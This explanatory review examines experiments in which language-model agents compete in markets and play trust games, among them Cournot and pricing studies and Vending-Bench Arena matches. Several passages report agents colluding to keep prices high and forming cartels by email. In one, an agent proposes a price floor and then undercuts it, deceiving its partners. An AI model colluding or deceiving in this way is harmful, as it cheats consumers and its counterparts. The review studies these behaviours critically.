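| Groups weaken dominance | Groups choose together, but each member leaves a separate review; other groups choose without a discussion | Dominance stays rare when the number of reviews is the same, and becomes common without discussion |
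| Managers copy their rivals | Some managers receive a menu from another run instead of their rival's | New dishes resemble the menu that the manager saw |

The first control would need a small change to the managers' prompts, because they refer to a rival. Another useful control would be a town where the second restaurant never changes its menu, prices or staff. If scores rose as much there as in the original runs, having a competitor might matter, but having two managers respond to each other would not.

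No replication of the restaurant town with these controls appears to have been published, but newer competition experiments do include comparisons of this kind. *CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) had language-model agents run companies in a shared market, then replaced one agent with a standard reference policy in the same company. The other agents stayed the same, as did the random seed, which fixes the simulation's chance events. The difference between the two runs shows what the agent contributed to its own company and to the others. Most of the eight agents in the main evaluation lost money on average, and some gains for one company came with losses for the market as a whole.

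In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) first ran their market without any language models. They paired seven ordinary learning algorithms in every combination, with ten runs for each pair, and added fixed monopoly prices and simple undercutting rules as further controls. Most of the algorithms drove prices down towards cost, but one, UCB, kept prices close to the maximum when it played against a copy of itself. High prices alone would therefore not show that language models behave differently from ordinary learning algorithms.

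The experiments also varied what the language-model agents could see and how the agents set prices. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round could keep prices high when they played against each other. Agents that saw only summaries of their own profits and set a range of prices for many rounds at a time moved towards competitive prices.

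## What do competition experiments show when theory predicts the outcome?

No theory specifies which menus CompeteAI's managers should have offered. For some simpler markets, though, economists can calculate what two self-interested firms would do, what the same firms would do if they acted as one, and how much either could gain by cheating the other. Experimenters can compare an agent's choices with these predictions and find that they contradict the theory, but they can't tell from the comparison why the agent made those choices.

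### A market small enough to solve

In a Cournot game, firms decide how much to produce, and the total quantity determines the price. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had agents that ran on Google's Gemini Pro play a two-player version. If the players produce x₁ and x₂, the first player's payoff is

π₁ = x₁ × (15 − x₁ − x₂)

This describes a firm with no production costs that sells x₁ units at a price of 15 minus the total quantity. Every extra unit lowers the price of all the others, including the rival's.

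Player 1's payoff is highest where its slope, 15 − 2x₁ − x₂, equals zero, so the best response to x₂ is (15 − x₂)/2. Both players are at their best response only when each produces 5, which is the Nash equilibrium. If the players acted as one firm, they would choose the total output X that maximises X(15 − X), which is 7.5, or 3.75 each. But a player who expects the other to produce 3.75 does best by producing 5.625.

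| Quantities | First player's payoff | Second player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 (Nash equilibrium) | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 3.75 and 3.75 (highest joint payoff) | 28.1 | 28.1 |
| 5.625 and 3.75 (first player deviates) | 31.6 | 21.1 |

Yao and colleagues call 3.75 units each the social optimum, but it is optimal only for the players. If they are firms, their customers get 7.5 units instead of 10 and pay 7.5 per unit instead of 5. This outcome counts as a success in research on cooperation and as harm to consumers in research on competition.

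### From 5 to 3.75

In the game that Yao and colleagues recorded, both agents began at the equilibrium. In round 2, agent 1 reduced its quantity to 4 while agent 2 stayed at 5. As a result, agent 1 earned 24 points instead of 25, and agent 2 earned 30 instead of 25. Agent 1 then went down to 3.75 and agent 2 to 4. By round 5, both were producing 3.75.

To describe this process, the researchers fitted a parameter called theta (θ). They assumed that an agent maximises its own payoff plus θ times its rival's. Setting the slope of that sum to zero gives

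θ = (15 − 2x₁ − x₂) / x₂

An agent with a θ of 0 looks after only itself, and one with a θ of 1 gives both payoffs equal weight.

| Round | Agent 1 produces | Agent 2 produces | θ of agent 1 | θ of agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 3–4 | 3.75 | 4 | 0.50, then 0.875 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 1 | 1 |

Yao and colleagues describe the rise in θ as the evolution of trust.

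### Why theta isn't a measure of trust

θ is calculated only from output quantities. It measures how far an agent's output falls short of what a selfish player would produce in a single round, and someone has to interpret that shortfall. Agent 1 produced 3.75 in both rounds 3 and 4, but its θ rose from 0.50 to 0.875 because its rival's output had fallen.

The value of θ also depends on what the agent expected its rival to do. Agent 2's θ of 0 in round 2 comes from comparing its 5 units with the 5 that agent 1 produced in round 1. If agent 2 had expected agent 1 to cut production to 4, its θ would have been 0.25.

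A completely selfish player can have a θ of 1. Suppose two players each produce 3.75 in a ten-round game. One cares only about its own total and believes its rival will produce 3.75 until somebody cheats, then 5 for the rest of the game. Cheating by producing 5.625 gains the player 3.5 points once but loses it 3.1 points in every later round. While another round remains, the player earns more by waiting to cheat, because it collects 28.1 and then 31.6 points instead of 31.6 and then 25. Its best plan is therefore to produce 3.75 for nine rounds and 5.625 in the tenth. An observer would calculate a θ of 1 in each of the first nine rounds and 0 in the last.

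Agent 1's first concession also makes sense for a selfish player, because giving up one point in round 2 is worthwhile if it leads to 3.1 extra points in most of the remaining rounds.

The agents' behaviour at the end of the game favours the selfish explanation. Agent 1 raised its output to 4.5 in round 9, and agent 2 chose 5.25, the exact best response to 4.5, in the final round. The agents more likely held back only while doing so could benefit them later. Yao and colleagues instead interpret the change as concern for the other player fading when there is no future cooperation to protect, but an agent that valued its rival's payoff would have as much reason to hold back in the last round as in the fifth. The agents may have worked out when to stop holding back, or they may have followed a familiar pattern, since cheating in the last round is a standard textbook result.

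Yao and colleagues also tested retaliation. In round 6 they made the opponent produce 5.625, and agent 1 responded with 5. In round 7 they made the opponent drop to 2.5, and agent 1 returned to 3.75. To explain these moves they added a second parameter, gamma (γ), for how strongly an agent is drawn towards its rival's quantity. One choice can't determine two unknowns, so they assumed that θ had fallen to 0 in round 6 and solved for γ. For round 7 they report a θ of 1 and a γ of 0. These values don't satisfy their equation when the opponent produces 2.5. They satisfy it only if agent 1 expected the opponent to go back to 3.75, and again nobody measured what agent 1 expected.

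Another problem is that the agents' behaviour depended on their instructions. When Yao and colleagues told agents to maximise profit in the current round only, the agents settled at the Nash equilibrium, so Gemini Pro could evidently find best responses. When the goal was total profit over many rounds, agents changed their quantities slowly, and the results depended on their opening moves. To study cooperation, the researchers used a longer prompt. The example prompt they give is from a different game, in which players bid for shares of a resource. In it, they told the agent that lower bids would benefit everyone, and instructed it to signal with a low bid, match a cooperative opponent and punish one that exploits it.

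The paper doesn't state which prompt produced the recorded Cournot rounds. If it resembled this one, the agents were carrying out a strategy they had been given. The experiment is therefore evidence of how Gemini Pro behaves under particular instructions, but poor evidence of a general disposition to cooperate. It had no human players, so it can't test whether the agents behave like people.

### Can agents keep prices high without talking?

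In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) studied sellers who choose prices. Their main results come from the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which CompeteAI also used. They avoided the prompt problem above by never suggesting cooperation, retaliation or price wars to the agents.

Two agents each set a price in each of 300 periods. A unit costs $1 to make, and a formula divides the customers between the sellers. The cheaper seller gets more customers but not all of them, and some people buy nothing. Each agent's prompt lists both prices and its own sales and profit for the last 100 periods, along with plans and insights it wrote for itself. The prompt doesn't give the demand formula or reveal that the rival is a machine, and the agents can communicate only through their prices. Fish and colleagues also ran versions with all money amounts multiplied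 by 3.2 or 10, in case the model reacted to the size of the numbers.

In the Nash equilibrium of a single period, each seller charges $1.47 and earns 22.29. A monopolist who owned both would charge $1.92 and earn 33.75 from each. Under the study's demand formula, a seller whose rival charges $1.92 could make about 41 that period by cutting its price to about $1.66, so the incentive to cheat is larger here than in the Cournot game.

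Fish and colleagues first tested five models as monopolists. Only GPT-4 settled near the best price in all three of its runs. This check is useful because a model that can't find a good price alone might mistakenly charge too much in competition.

In the main experiment, GPT-4 agents consistently charged more than the equilibrium price, but how much more depended on a few lines of the prompt. Both versions gave long-run profit as the top priority. One repeated the point and told the agent not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky experiments and mentioned that charging less than a competitor usually increases sales. Over 21 runs each, the first version led to clearly higher prices, some of them above the monopoly level, and to profits close to the monopoly level. The averages for three other combinations, over the last 50 periods, were:

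| | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | $1.47 | 22.29 |
| GPT-4, prompt mentions undercutting | $1.69 | 28.62 |
| GPT-4, the same, but earlier profit is better | $1.69 | 28.25 |
| GPT-5.2, prompt repeats the profit goal | $1.79 | 27.19 |
| Monopoly | $1.92 | 33.75 |

The wording probably affected agents by triggering different habits of business talk. The effect doesn't come from new information about customers, because when Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether undercutting a competitor typically increases sales, all 20 with the profit-focused prompt said yes. Permission to take risks might justify some difference in behaviour, but an agent that worked out its best price from the incentives should not react so strongly to a reminder of something it already knows. Fish and colleagues found a similar effect in auctions, where agents made far more profit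 after reading that low bids save money than after reading that high bids win.

### Fear of price wars

In economic theory, selfish sellers can keep prices high if each expects the other to punish a price cut. Fish and colleagues therefore looked for signs that the agents expected such punishment and carried it out.

The researchers went back to earlier points in the recorded games, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. On average, the new price was about 4 cents higher than the original. Sentences about undercutting lowered the price by about the same amount. This is better evidence than the model's explanations alone because it shows that the written plans affect prices. However, the replacement also erased the agent's insights, so the sentence wasn't the only thing that changed. Price wars also came up in only 239 of the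 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans.

The evidence that agents punish price cuts is weaker. Under the profit-focused prompt, when one agent's price fell by 10 cents, the other's fell by about 1 cent in the next period. Under the other prompt, it fell by about a fifth of a cent. If these averages also applied to large cuts, a seller who went from $1.92 to $1.66 would see its rival's price fall by less than 3 cents, far too little to make the cut unprofitable. Agents might react much more strongly to large cuts, but the averages don't show this.

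Games between agents with different prompts support the same conclusion. When an agent with the profit-focused prompt played one whose prompt mentioned undercutting, the second agent charged less and earned more. The profit-focused agent lowered its prices somewhat compared with games against an agent with the same prompt, but not enough to prevent this. GPT-4's high prices were therefore partly due to a tendency that a rival could exploit.

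Fish and colleagues measure the disposition of language models, which they treat as a new kind of economic agent, without claiming that the models stand in for human sellers. They also show why asking a model about its disposition isn't enough. When they asked GPT-4 through ChatGPT whether it would lead them into collusion, it answered that it would not.

### Do newer agents collude?

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused prompt. The average price was 71% of the way from the equilibrium level to the monopoly level, and the average profit was 43% of the way, so GPT-4 was not the only model to set high prices. The median profit, 29.19, was higher than the average, probably because a few low-profit runs pulled the average down.

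Varying sellers' patience is a sharper test of strategic reasoning. A seller who cares little about the future has less to lose from a price war and should undercut more. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is better than later profit, and prices barely changed. But they didn't specify how much better, and a slight preference for earlier profit is compatible with high prices. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) specified a discount factor, a number for how much next period's profit is worth today. Patient agents kept prices above the competitive level while short-sighted agents priced competitively, as the theory predicts for selfish sellers.

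The same study found that collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew. Three patient agents raised prices by 36%, four by 11% and five by 3%. When language-model agents faced sellers that used Q-learning, a method that learns prices by trial and error, prices stayed near the competitive level and no lasting collusion developed within 1,000 periods. Two copies of one model are therefore close to the most favourable case for high prices, and real markets often have more sellers and a mixture of pricing software.

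Other experiments changed what the sellers could do. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) gave agents several products in a Cournot market, and the agents divided the market between them. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) optimised the agents' instructions for profit. Prices became more stable, profits moved closer to the monopoly level, and the behaviour carried over to markets not used in the optimisation. A company could optimise its agents' instructions this way in good faith, because the method doesn't require anyone to ask for collusion.

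In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), agents based on GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet traded in a market where both buyers and sellers make offers. Sellers colluded more when they could message each other, but sessions with more collusion often brought them less profit overall. A study that reports only prices may therefore not distinguish a tendency to collude from the skill to profit from it.

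### Contests that measure business skill

Some newer competitions rank models by how much money they make. *Market-Bench* (Zheng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) has 20 models compete as retailers in one market, each starting with 22,500 units of money. In each of six rounds, the models bid against each other for stock, then set prices and write an advertising slogan. Simulated shoppers are more likely to notice a seller whose slogan suits them, and they buy from the cheapest seller they have noticed.

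Over ten runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro made an average profit of 36,589, while most models earned less than a tenth of that. One small Qwen model earned nothing because it never submitted a valid bid. Profit was closely related to the share of demand that a retailer could meet (a rank correlation of 0.88) and hardly related to how well its slogans suited the shoppers (0.16). The link with supply is nearly guaranteed by the design, since a shop without stock can't sell. The weak link with slogans may also be partly due to the design, because the slogans all suited shoppers about equally well and the most patient shoppers could consider all 20 sellers whatever their slogans said.

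Market-Bench measures skill at running this particular business against these rivals. Zheng and colleagues don't calculate an equilibrium, so 36,589 could be close to the best possible profit or far below it. No human retailers played either.

*Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI testing company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a simulated vending machine to run for a year, and scores it by its final bank balance. Andon Labs describes this as a measure of whether models can stay coherent and manage a business over a long period. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

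In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs ran each of three models alone six times and then ran them against each other in four Arena games.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

The solo games are close to the one-restaurant run that CompeteAI lacked. All three models ended with less money when they had rivals, as theory predicts, although Opus 5.5's drop was much smaller than the others'. If the solo and competitive games also differ in other ways, such as the number of customers, competition may not account for the whole drop.

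### Cartels by email

Readers can find collusion in the Arena's emails without calculating the equilibrium price. In a July 2026 game described by TechCrunch (quoted in Reece, 2026), three models were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and when the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. If customers go to the cheapest machine, the model gives up one cent per bottle and wins most of the sales, just as a player in the Cournot game gains by producing more than 3.75. One episode can't show whether the model was reasoning strategically or repeating a familiar story about cartels, in which a member proposes a deal and then undercuts it.

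Repeated games provide more evidence about a model's disposition. According to Andon Labs, Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times in its tests, rejected it each time and never took part. If the two models had the same tendency to collude, the probability of collusion in all six of Opus 5's Arena games and none of Opus 5.5's four would be about 0.5%. But the models faced different rivals, and a model with willing partners has more opportunities to collude.

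Willingness to collude hasn't moved steadily in one direction as Anthropic released new models. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes Claude Opus 4.8 declining to collude because it was risky and "probably against the rules". A few weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price collusion in a match against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

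Opus 4.8 apparently behaved well because it considered what penalties the simulation might contain, so its good behaviour may not carry over to settings where it expects none. An experimenter could test this by telling the model in some games that regulators punish price-fixing and in others that nobody enforces the rules.

### A comparison with human competitors

Few competition experiments can test whether agents resemble people, because few have human results from the same contest. Competitions for search rankings are an exception. Publishers write documents for a search query, see how a search engine ranks them, and revise their text to rank higher in the next round. Researchers had already run such contests with people, mostly students, as Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues explain in *CSP* (2025), an early description of their simulator.

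*LEMSS* (2025), by the same team, introduces a platform where language models replace the human publishers, and compares their documents with those from human contests. The models reduced the variety of content more than the human publishers did. In Market-Bench, which had no human comparison, the retailers' slogans also quickly became alike. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to mimicry, but sellers who receive the same feedback about the same shoppers could also develop similar slogans independently.

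The result from the ranking contests counts against using models as stand-ins for human publishers, at least for studying variety. It doesn't show that the models compete badly, since copying the top-ranked document may be a good way to win. The comparison with humans is also limited, because students in a contest may write differently from people who publish for a living.

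## How was trust measured with simulated people, and did GPT-4 match humans?

Xie and colleagues presented their trust study at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2024. Unlike most competition experiments, the study can be compared with human results from nearly the same tasks. The team turned published human experiments into prompts and checked whether agents reacted to each change in the game as people had. They concluded that GPT-4 agents match humans closely enough to make simulating human trust feasible.

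### Fifty-three likeable people

To get varied participants, Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write 53 personas from a template that covered name, age, gender, address, job and background. The paper prints five of them: a software engineer in New York, a chef in Miami, a paediatrician in Chicago, a police officer in Los Angeles and a fashion designer in San Francisco. All are between 25 and 40, good at their jobs and likeable. The paediatrician is compassionate and gentle, the police officer follows a strict code of ethics, and the chef loves hosting dinner parties. If the other 48 are similar, the personas may have made the agents more generous in the games.

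Some of the prompts also tell the model to "completely forget that you are an ai model" and to simulate a human being. This sentence appears in the sample prompts for three variants of the trust game: one that asks for step-by-step thinking, one that tells the agent to trust or not to trust, and one that describes the partner as a real person. It doesn't appear in the five printed personas. Xie and colleagues put only the instruction added for each variant in bold, which suggests the sentence was already part of the standard prompt, but the paper doesn't confirm this. An agent that follows the sentence is playing a human role, so its choices are better evidence of how the model portrays people than of any disposition of its own.

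Xie and colleagues tested eleven models. One was GPT-4, which had also written the personas it played. The others were four older OpenAI models, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and three sizes of Vicuna, a family of chat models built on Llama. The smallest models have 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

### Six games

| Game | Sender's choice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game | How much of $10 to send | The receiver gets three times as much and may return some |
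| Dictator game | How much of $10 to send | The receiver gets three times as much and cannot return any |
| MAP trust game | $10 each for certain, or trust the receiver | $15 each if the receiver is trustworthy; otherwise $8 for the sender and $22 for the receiver |
| Risky dictator game | $10 each for certain, or take the risk | The same amounts, but chance decides |
| Lottery games | $5 for certain, or risk it at 46% odds | $10 or nothing, depending on another player in one version and on a bet in the other |
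| Repeated trust game | How much of $10 to send, every round | As in the trust game, with the same partner |

MAP stands for "minimum acceptable probability", the lowest chance of a good outcome at which a person would take the risk. Most of the games are useful in pairs, because if two games differ in only one respect, a change in behaviour between them must come from that difference or from chance.

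### Sending money and trusting someone

Xie and colleagues set two conditions for counting an agent as trusting. It must send a positive amount that it can afford, and its written beliefs, desires and intentions must explain that amount. Every model met the first condition except the smallest Llama 2, which often named impossible amounts.

Average gifts ranged from $3.55 for the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to $7.40 for the smallest Vicuna. People in the comparison experiment sent an average of $5.97. By this measure, the closest match was text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, at $5.89. GPT-4 averaged $6.92.

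The condition about written reasons excludes agents that pick a number at random, but it doesn't separate trust from other motives. Xie and colleagues' example of a highly trusting GPT-4 persona gives all $10 and mentions trust, but also describes the gift as a chance to "add what I can to someone else's life". That is a reason for charity, and it would apply just as well if the receiver could never repay. (Whether such reasons explain an agent's choices at all is a separate problem.)

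### How much of the gift depends on repayment?

The dictator game addresses this problem because its receiver cannot repay. James Cox developed the comparison as part of a set of three games. His *Implications of Game Triads for Observations of Trust and Reciprocity* (2000) presents the set as a way to separate trust and reciprocity from concern for other people's payoffs.

| | Trust game | Dictator game | Difference | Share of the trust-game gift |
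|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $6.0 | $3.6 | $2.4 | 40% |
| GPT-4 | $6.9 | $6.3 | $0.6 | 9% |

GPT-4 agents, like people, sent more when the receiver could repay, but they sent most of the money even when the receiver could not. Generosity matters for people too. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) describes the part of the human gift that comes from expecting repayment as relatively small, both in Cox's study and in an earlier one. For GPT-4, that part is so small that it may be zero.

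Xie and colleagues report p = 0.05 for GPT-4 from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.10. The choice of test matters because they may not have fixed the direction beforehand. They write that Llama2-13b did not send more in the trust game, yet their table gives it p = 0.03. Most likely, Llama2-13b sent significantly less in the trust game, and they tested in whichever direction the data showed a difference. None of the nine p-values in the table is above 0.50, which fits this explanation.

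However, the test treats the two sets of gifts as coming from unrelated participants. If the same 53 personas played both games, comparing each persona's gifts in the two games would remove some of the noise and might strengthen the evidence.

The averages and p-values also give a rough 95% interval for each difference: about −$0.10 to $1.30 for GPT-4, and about $0.40 to $4.40 for people. The interval for people is wider because Cox's experiment was small. The effect of possible repayment is probably larger in people than in GPT-4, but these data are too imprecise to show how much larger.

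Two details of the prompts could also have affected GPT-4's gifts. The dictator prompt leaves out the sentence about returning money but never tells the agent that the receiver can't return any. An agent that assumed repayment was still possible would send more, which would shrink the difference between the games. Neither prompt gives the receiver any starting money, whereas both players start with $10 in the original investment game, so the receiver may have seemed to need a gift more.

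*Studying the Robustness of the Triadic Trust Design with Mechanical Turk Subjects* (Mayo, McCabe and Krueger, 2020) repeated Cox's three games with people from an online job market. Senders again showed trust, but the study did not reproduce Cox's evidence that receivers repay out of reciprocity. Xie and colleagues didn't use the game that isolates the receiver's reciprocity, so their study can't show whether GPT-4 returns money because someone trusted it or because it would share it anyway.

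### What odds does a sender need?

In the MAP trust game, a sender who trusts gets $15 with probability p and $8 otherwise. A sender who cares only about the average payoff should trust when

15p + 8(1 − p) > 10

which means when p is above 2/7, or about 0.29. At p = 0.2, trusting brings $9.40 on average, and at p = 0.3 it brings $10.10.

The game comes from *Trust, risk and betrayal* (Bohnet and Zeckhauser, 2004), which tested whether trusting a stranger is the same as taking a bet. Each sender stated the lowest probability of having a trustworthy receiver at which they would take the risk. If the actual share of trustworthy receivers was at least that high, the sender's own receiver decided the outcome. Otherwise the sender got the safe $10. Senders had no reason to misstate their threshold, because it determined whether they played but did not change their odds.

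Other participants faced the same payoffs but drew a marble from a bowl. In one version the draw also set a second person's payoff, and in the other it affected nobody else.

| What decides the outcome | Participants who stated a threshold | Average threshold | Median threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 31 | 54% | 50% |
| Chance, with a second person affected | 29 | 32% | 29% |
| Chance, with nobody else affected | 25 | 37% | 30% |

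People asked for odds near the break-even point when chance decided the outcome, but wanted much better odds for the same money when a person decided. Bohnet and Zeckhauser call this betrayal aversion, meaning that losing $2 because someone exploited you feels worse than losing $2 to bad luck. They acknowledge that their data can't exclude other explanations, such as a dislike of giving up control. The pattern itself is fairly well supported. In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues found that people in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States were generally less willing to take a risk on a person than on chance.

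Xie and colleagues thought models would struggle to state a threshold, so they gave the agents ten values of p, from 0.1 to 1.0, and asked at each one whether they would trust. They plotted the share of personas who trusted at each value next to a human curve built from people's stated thresholds. For most models the share rose as the odds improved, and GPT-4's curve looked most like the human one. The team judged this from the shape of the curves and reported no measure of the distance between them.

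A rising curve shows that an agent takes account of probability, but a selfish player's curve would also rise, jumping from 0% to 100% between p = 0.2 and p = 0.3. Xie and colleagues illustrate GPT-4's sense of risk with a simulated police officer who refuses to trust at p = 0.1 and agrees at p = 0.9. Anyone who wanted more money would make the same choices, since trusting pays $8.70 on average at p = 0.1 and $14.30 at p = 0.9.

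GPT-4's human-like curve could occur with or without betrayal aversion. Showing the aversion would require testing whether GPT-4 needs better odds to trust a person than to bet on chance. The informative values of p are in the middle. At p = 0.4, the medians above imply that fewer than half of people would trust a person, while more than half would take the same odds from a bowl of marbles. Xie and colleagues gave the models both games but don't report a comparison of the two games, so they haven't established that GPT-4 is averse to betrayal.

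Even a direct comparison would be hard to interpret because of the wording of the risky dictator game. The agent is told that the other player can't make any decisions, and is then asked, "Would you trust the other player?" An agent that takes the question literally is still considering trust in a person. Asking whether it would accept the gamble would avoid this problem.

### A person or a bet?

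Unlike the risk experiment, the lottery games compare trusting a person with taking a gamble. The payoffs are also different. An agent can keep $5 or risk it for a 46% chance of $10. In the "people" version, the outcome depends on whether another player is trustworthy, and in the "gamble" version it depends on a bet. Taking the risk brings $4.60 on average, so a player who cares only about money should keep the $5 in both versions.

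| | Trust the person | Take the bet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 29% | 25 points |
| GPT-4 | 72% | 21% | 51 points |
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 94% | 68% | 26 points |

Eight of the nine models in this comparison trusted the person more often than they took the bet, so the direction of the effect doesn't set GPT-4 apart. But GPT-4 mostly turned down a losing bet, as people did, while the other eight models accepted it between 68% and 94% of the time. GPT-3.5 almost exactly matched the size of the human gap between the two versions, but it took far more risks than people did in both. Which model is more human-like therefore depends on whether one compares the gap or the rate of risk-taking in each version.

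Xie and colleagues attribute the gap to prosocial preference, an inclination to trust people in social situations. But their prompts differ in more than the presence of a person:

- In the people version the other player gets nothing unless the agent trusts, and then gets $10 or $20. In the gamble version nobody else gains.
- The people version asks what the agent would do, while the gamble version asks what it should do.
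- The gamble version talks about trusting "the bet", and text about betting is full of warnings.

An agent that simply likes giving money away would trust the person and refuse the bet. So would one that avoids anything resembling gambling.

The human figures come from *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011), in which 35 Cornell students faced both choices. Trusting also benefited the receiver, so the students may have trusted in order to help. The paper describes another experiment that tested this explanation. In it, 57% of participants trusted a person and 25% bet on a coin flip. When the coin flip also paid another person the same amount as the trust game, 28% took the bet, so helping someone was apparently not enough to make people take the risk. No such control exists for GPT-4, though it would be easy to run.

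Fetchenhauer and Dunning also had 40 students make both choices at 80% odds, which Xie and colleagues did not try with the models. The gap disappeared, with 70.0% of the students trusting the person and 77.5% taking the bet. Better odds raised betting by 49 percentage points but trust by only 16, and the rise in trust could be due to chance. People seemed to decide whether to bet based on the odds, but whether to trust a person mostly on other grounds. If GPT-4 works the same way, its trust should also stay much the same at 80% odds. If it instead generally favors people over bets, the gap should remain.

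These students did the opposite of Bohnet and Zeckhauser's participants, who were warier of a person than of chance. Fetchenhauer and Dunning suggest that the difference comes from the procedure. Someone who states a threshold sets the terms for entering a relationship and can stay out, whereas someone who already has a partner must either trust that person or openly show distrust, which most people dislike. In another of their experiments, more than 60% of senders trusted a partner they already had, but only about 35% chose to trust when that was the only way to get a partner.

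This explanation also complicates the risk experiment. The human curve comes from people who stated thresholds, while the agents answered yes or no about a player already in the game with them. These procedures may produce different behaviour even among humans.

### Seven rounds with the same partner

Xie and colleagues had 16 pairs of GPT-4 personas play seven rounds of the repeated trust game. They compared the results with those of 16 human pairs, whose data they read off the graphs in a 2004 study by Cochard and colleagues. They looked for three patterns they considered common among people, counting a change of up to 10% between rounds as stable.

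| Pattern | GPT-4 pairs |
|---|---|
| The receiver usually returns more than the sender gave | 14 of 16 (87.5%) |
| The ratio of money returned to money sent stays stable, except in the last round | 14 of 16 (87.5%) |
| The amounts don't fluctuate often | 16 of 16 (100%) |

These patterns are easy to produce. The receiver gets three times what the sender gave, so returning more than a third of it produces the first. Suppose one simple program always sends $5 and another always returns half of what it gets. The receiver returns $7.50 each round, and neither the amounts nor their ratio ever changes. This pair would show all three patterns without either program forming any expectation about the other.

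A model can still fail these tests. In an earlier version of the study, GPT-4 pairs scored 15, 16 and 15 out of 16, while GPT-3.5 pairs scored 11, 11 and 7. Passing shows that GPT-4 plays consistently, which GPT-3.5 often did not do.

One GPT-4 pair that the paper describes round by round behaves much like the two programs, except that the sender gives more each round. It gives $7 in round 3, then $8, $9 and $10. The receiver returns half of the tripled sum each time ($10.50, $12, $13.50 and $15) and explains this as sharing fairly. The sender raises its gift by a dollar a round to test whether the pattern will last. Raising the gift is a sensible response to the receiver's record, but raising it by only a dollar is cautious, since every extra dollar sent to this receiver brings back $1.50.

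The receiver's equal splits look more like a social script. A person might split evenly for most of the game and then keep everything at the end. Xie and colleagues allow for this by not requiring the ratio to stay stable in the last round. But their prompts don't include the number of rounds, so an agent can't know which is the last. The experiment therefore can't show whether GPT-4 would exploit the final round, where a strategic receiver and a fair one differ most.

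### Changing the partner or the instructions

Xie and colleagues also varied the ordinary trust game to see what affects the amounts that agents send. For GPT-4, the averages were:

| Change to the trust game | GPT-4 sends |
|---|---|
| None | $6.9 |
| The receiver is a woman | $7.5 |
| The receiver is a man | $6.7 |
| The receiver is a language model | $5.8 |
| The receiver is "a real person" | $7.3 |
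| The agent "must not" trust the receiver | $5.8 |
| The agent "needs to" trust the receiver | $7.4 |
| The agent must think step by step | $6.9 |

Most models sent more to women than to men. One journalist persona played by GPT-4 gave $5 to a male receiver and all $10 to a female one. If gifts vary about as much here as in the comparison with the dictator game, GPT-4's 80-cent gap is roughly twice its standard error, so it is probably real. Xie and colleagues call it a bias, and people may share it. When Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked senders whom they would trust, 40% named only women and 9% only men. The models' gifts also changed with the receiver's race.

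Most models gave less to a language model than to a human. GPT-4's gap of $1.50 was more than twice the effect of ruling out repayment. However, the prompts also differ in other ways. The language-model version calls the partner "complicated" and refers to it as "it", and the human version adds its sentence to the persona instead of to the rules of the game. An agent might trust machines less, or it might give less to anything described as complicated. Describing the human partner as complicated too would help distinguish these explanations.

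Telling GPT-4 not to trust lowered its average gift by only $1.10, to about what people send without any instruction. The agents may have ignored the instruction, or they may have obeyed it and still sent most of their money out of kindness. GPT-4 sent $6.3 in the dictator game, where trust plays no part. A doctor persona whose prompt told it to trust gave the full $10 and said it had "no expectations on the return".

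Xie and colleagues conclude that agents' trust is easier to undermine than to enhance, because most models reduced their gifts when told not to trust, while only a few followed both that instruction and the instruction to trust. GPT-4's decrease was about twice its increase. But the instruction not to trust used "must not", which is stronger than the "need to" in the instruction to trust. GPT-4 also had less room to increase its gift, since it already sent about $7 out of $10. The conclusion may be right, but a fair test would use equally strong wording and a starting gift near $5.

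Telling GPT-4 to think step by step didn't change its average. The agents were already writing out their beliefs, desires and intentions before each decision, so the extra instruction may not have led to much more reasoning.

### What behavioural alignment establishes

Xie and colleagues use "behavioural alignment" to mean that models and people are similar in what affects their behaviour and how it changes over time. They distinguish this from the usual sense of alignment in AI research, which concerns the values that make a model safe and helpful. Looking at several influences on behaviour is better than comparing one average, because an agent could send $5.97 for reasons unrelated to trust but is less likely to react like a person to several changes by accident.

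An agent could plausibly match people by chance, because in practice the team mainly checks whether an effect goes in the same direction. An agent that reacted in a random direction to each of repayment, odds and the presence of a person would match people on all three one time in eight. Smaller models also matched people on some of these comparisons.

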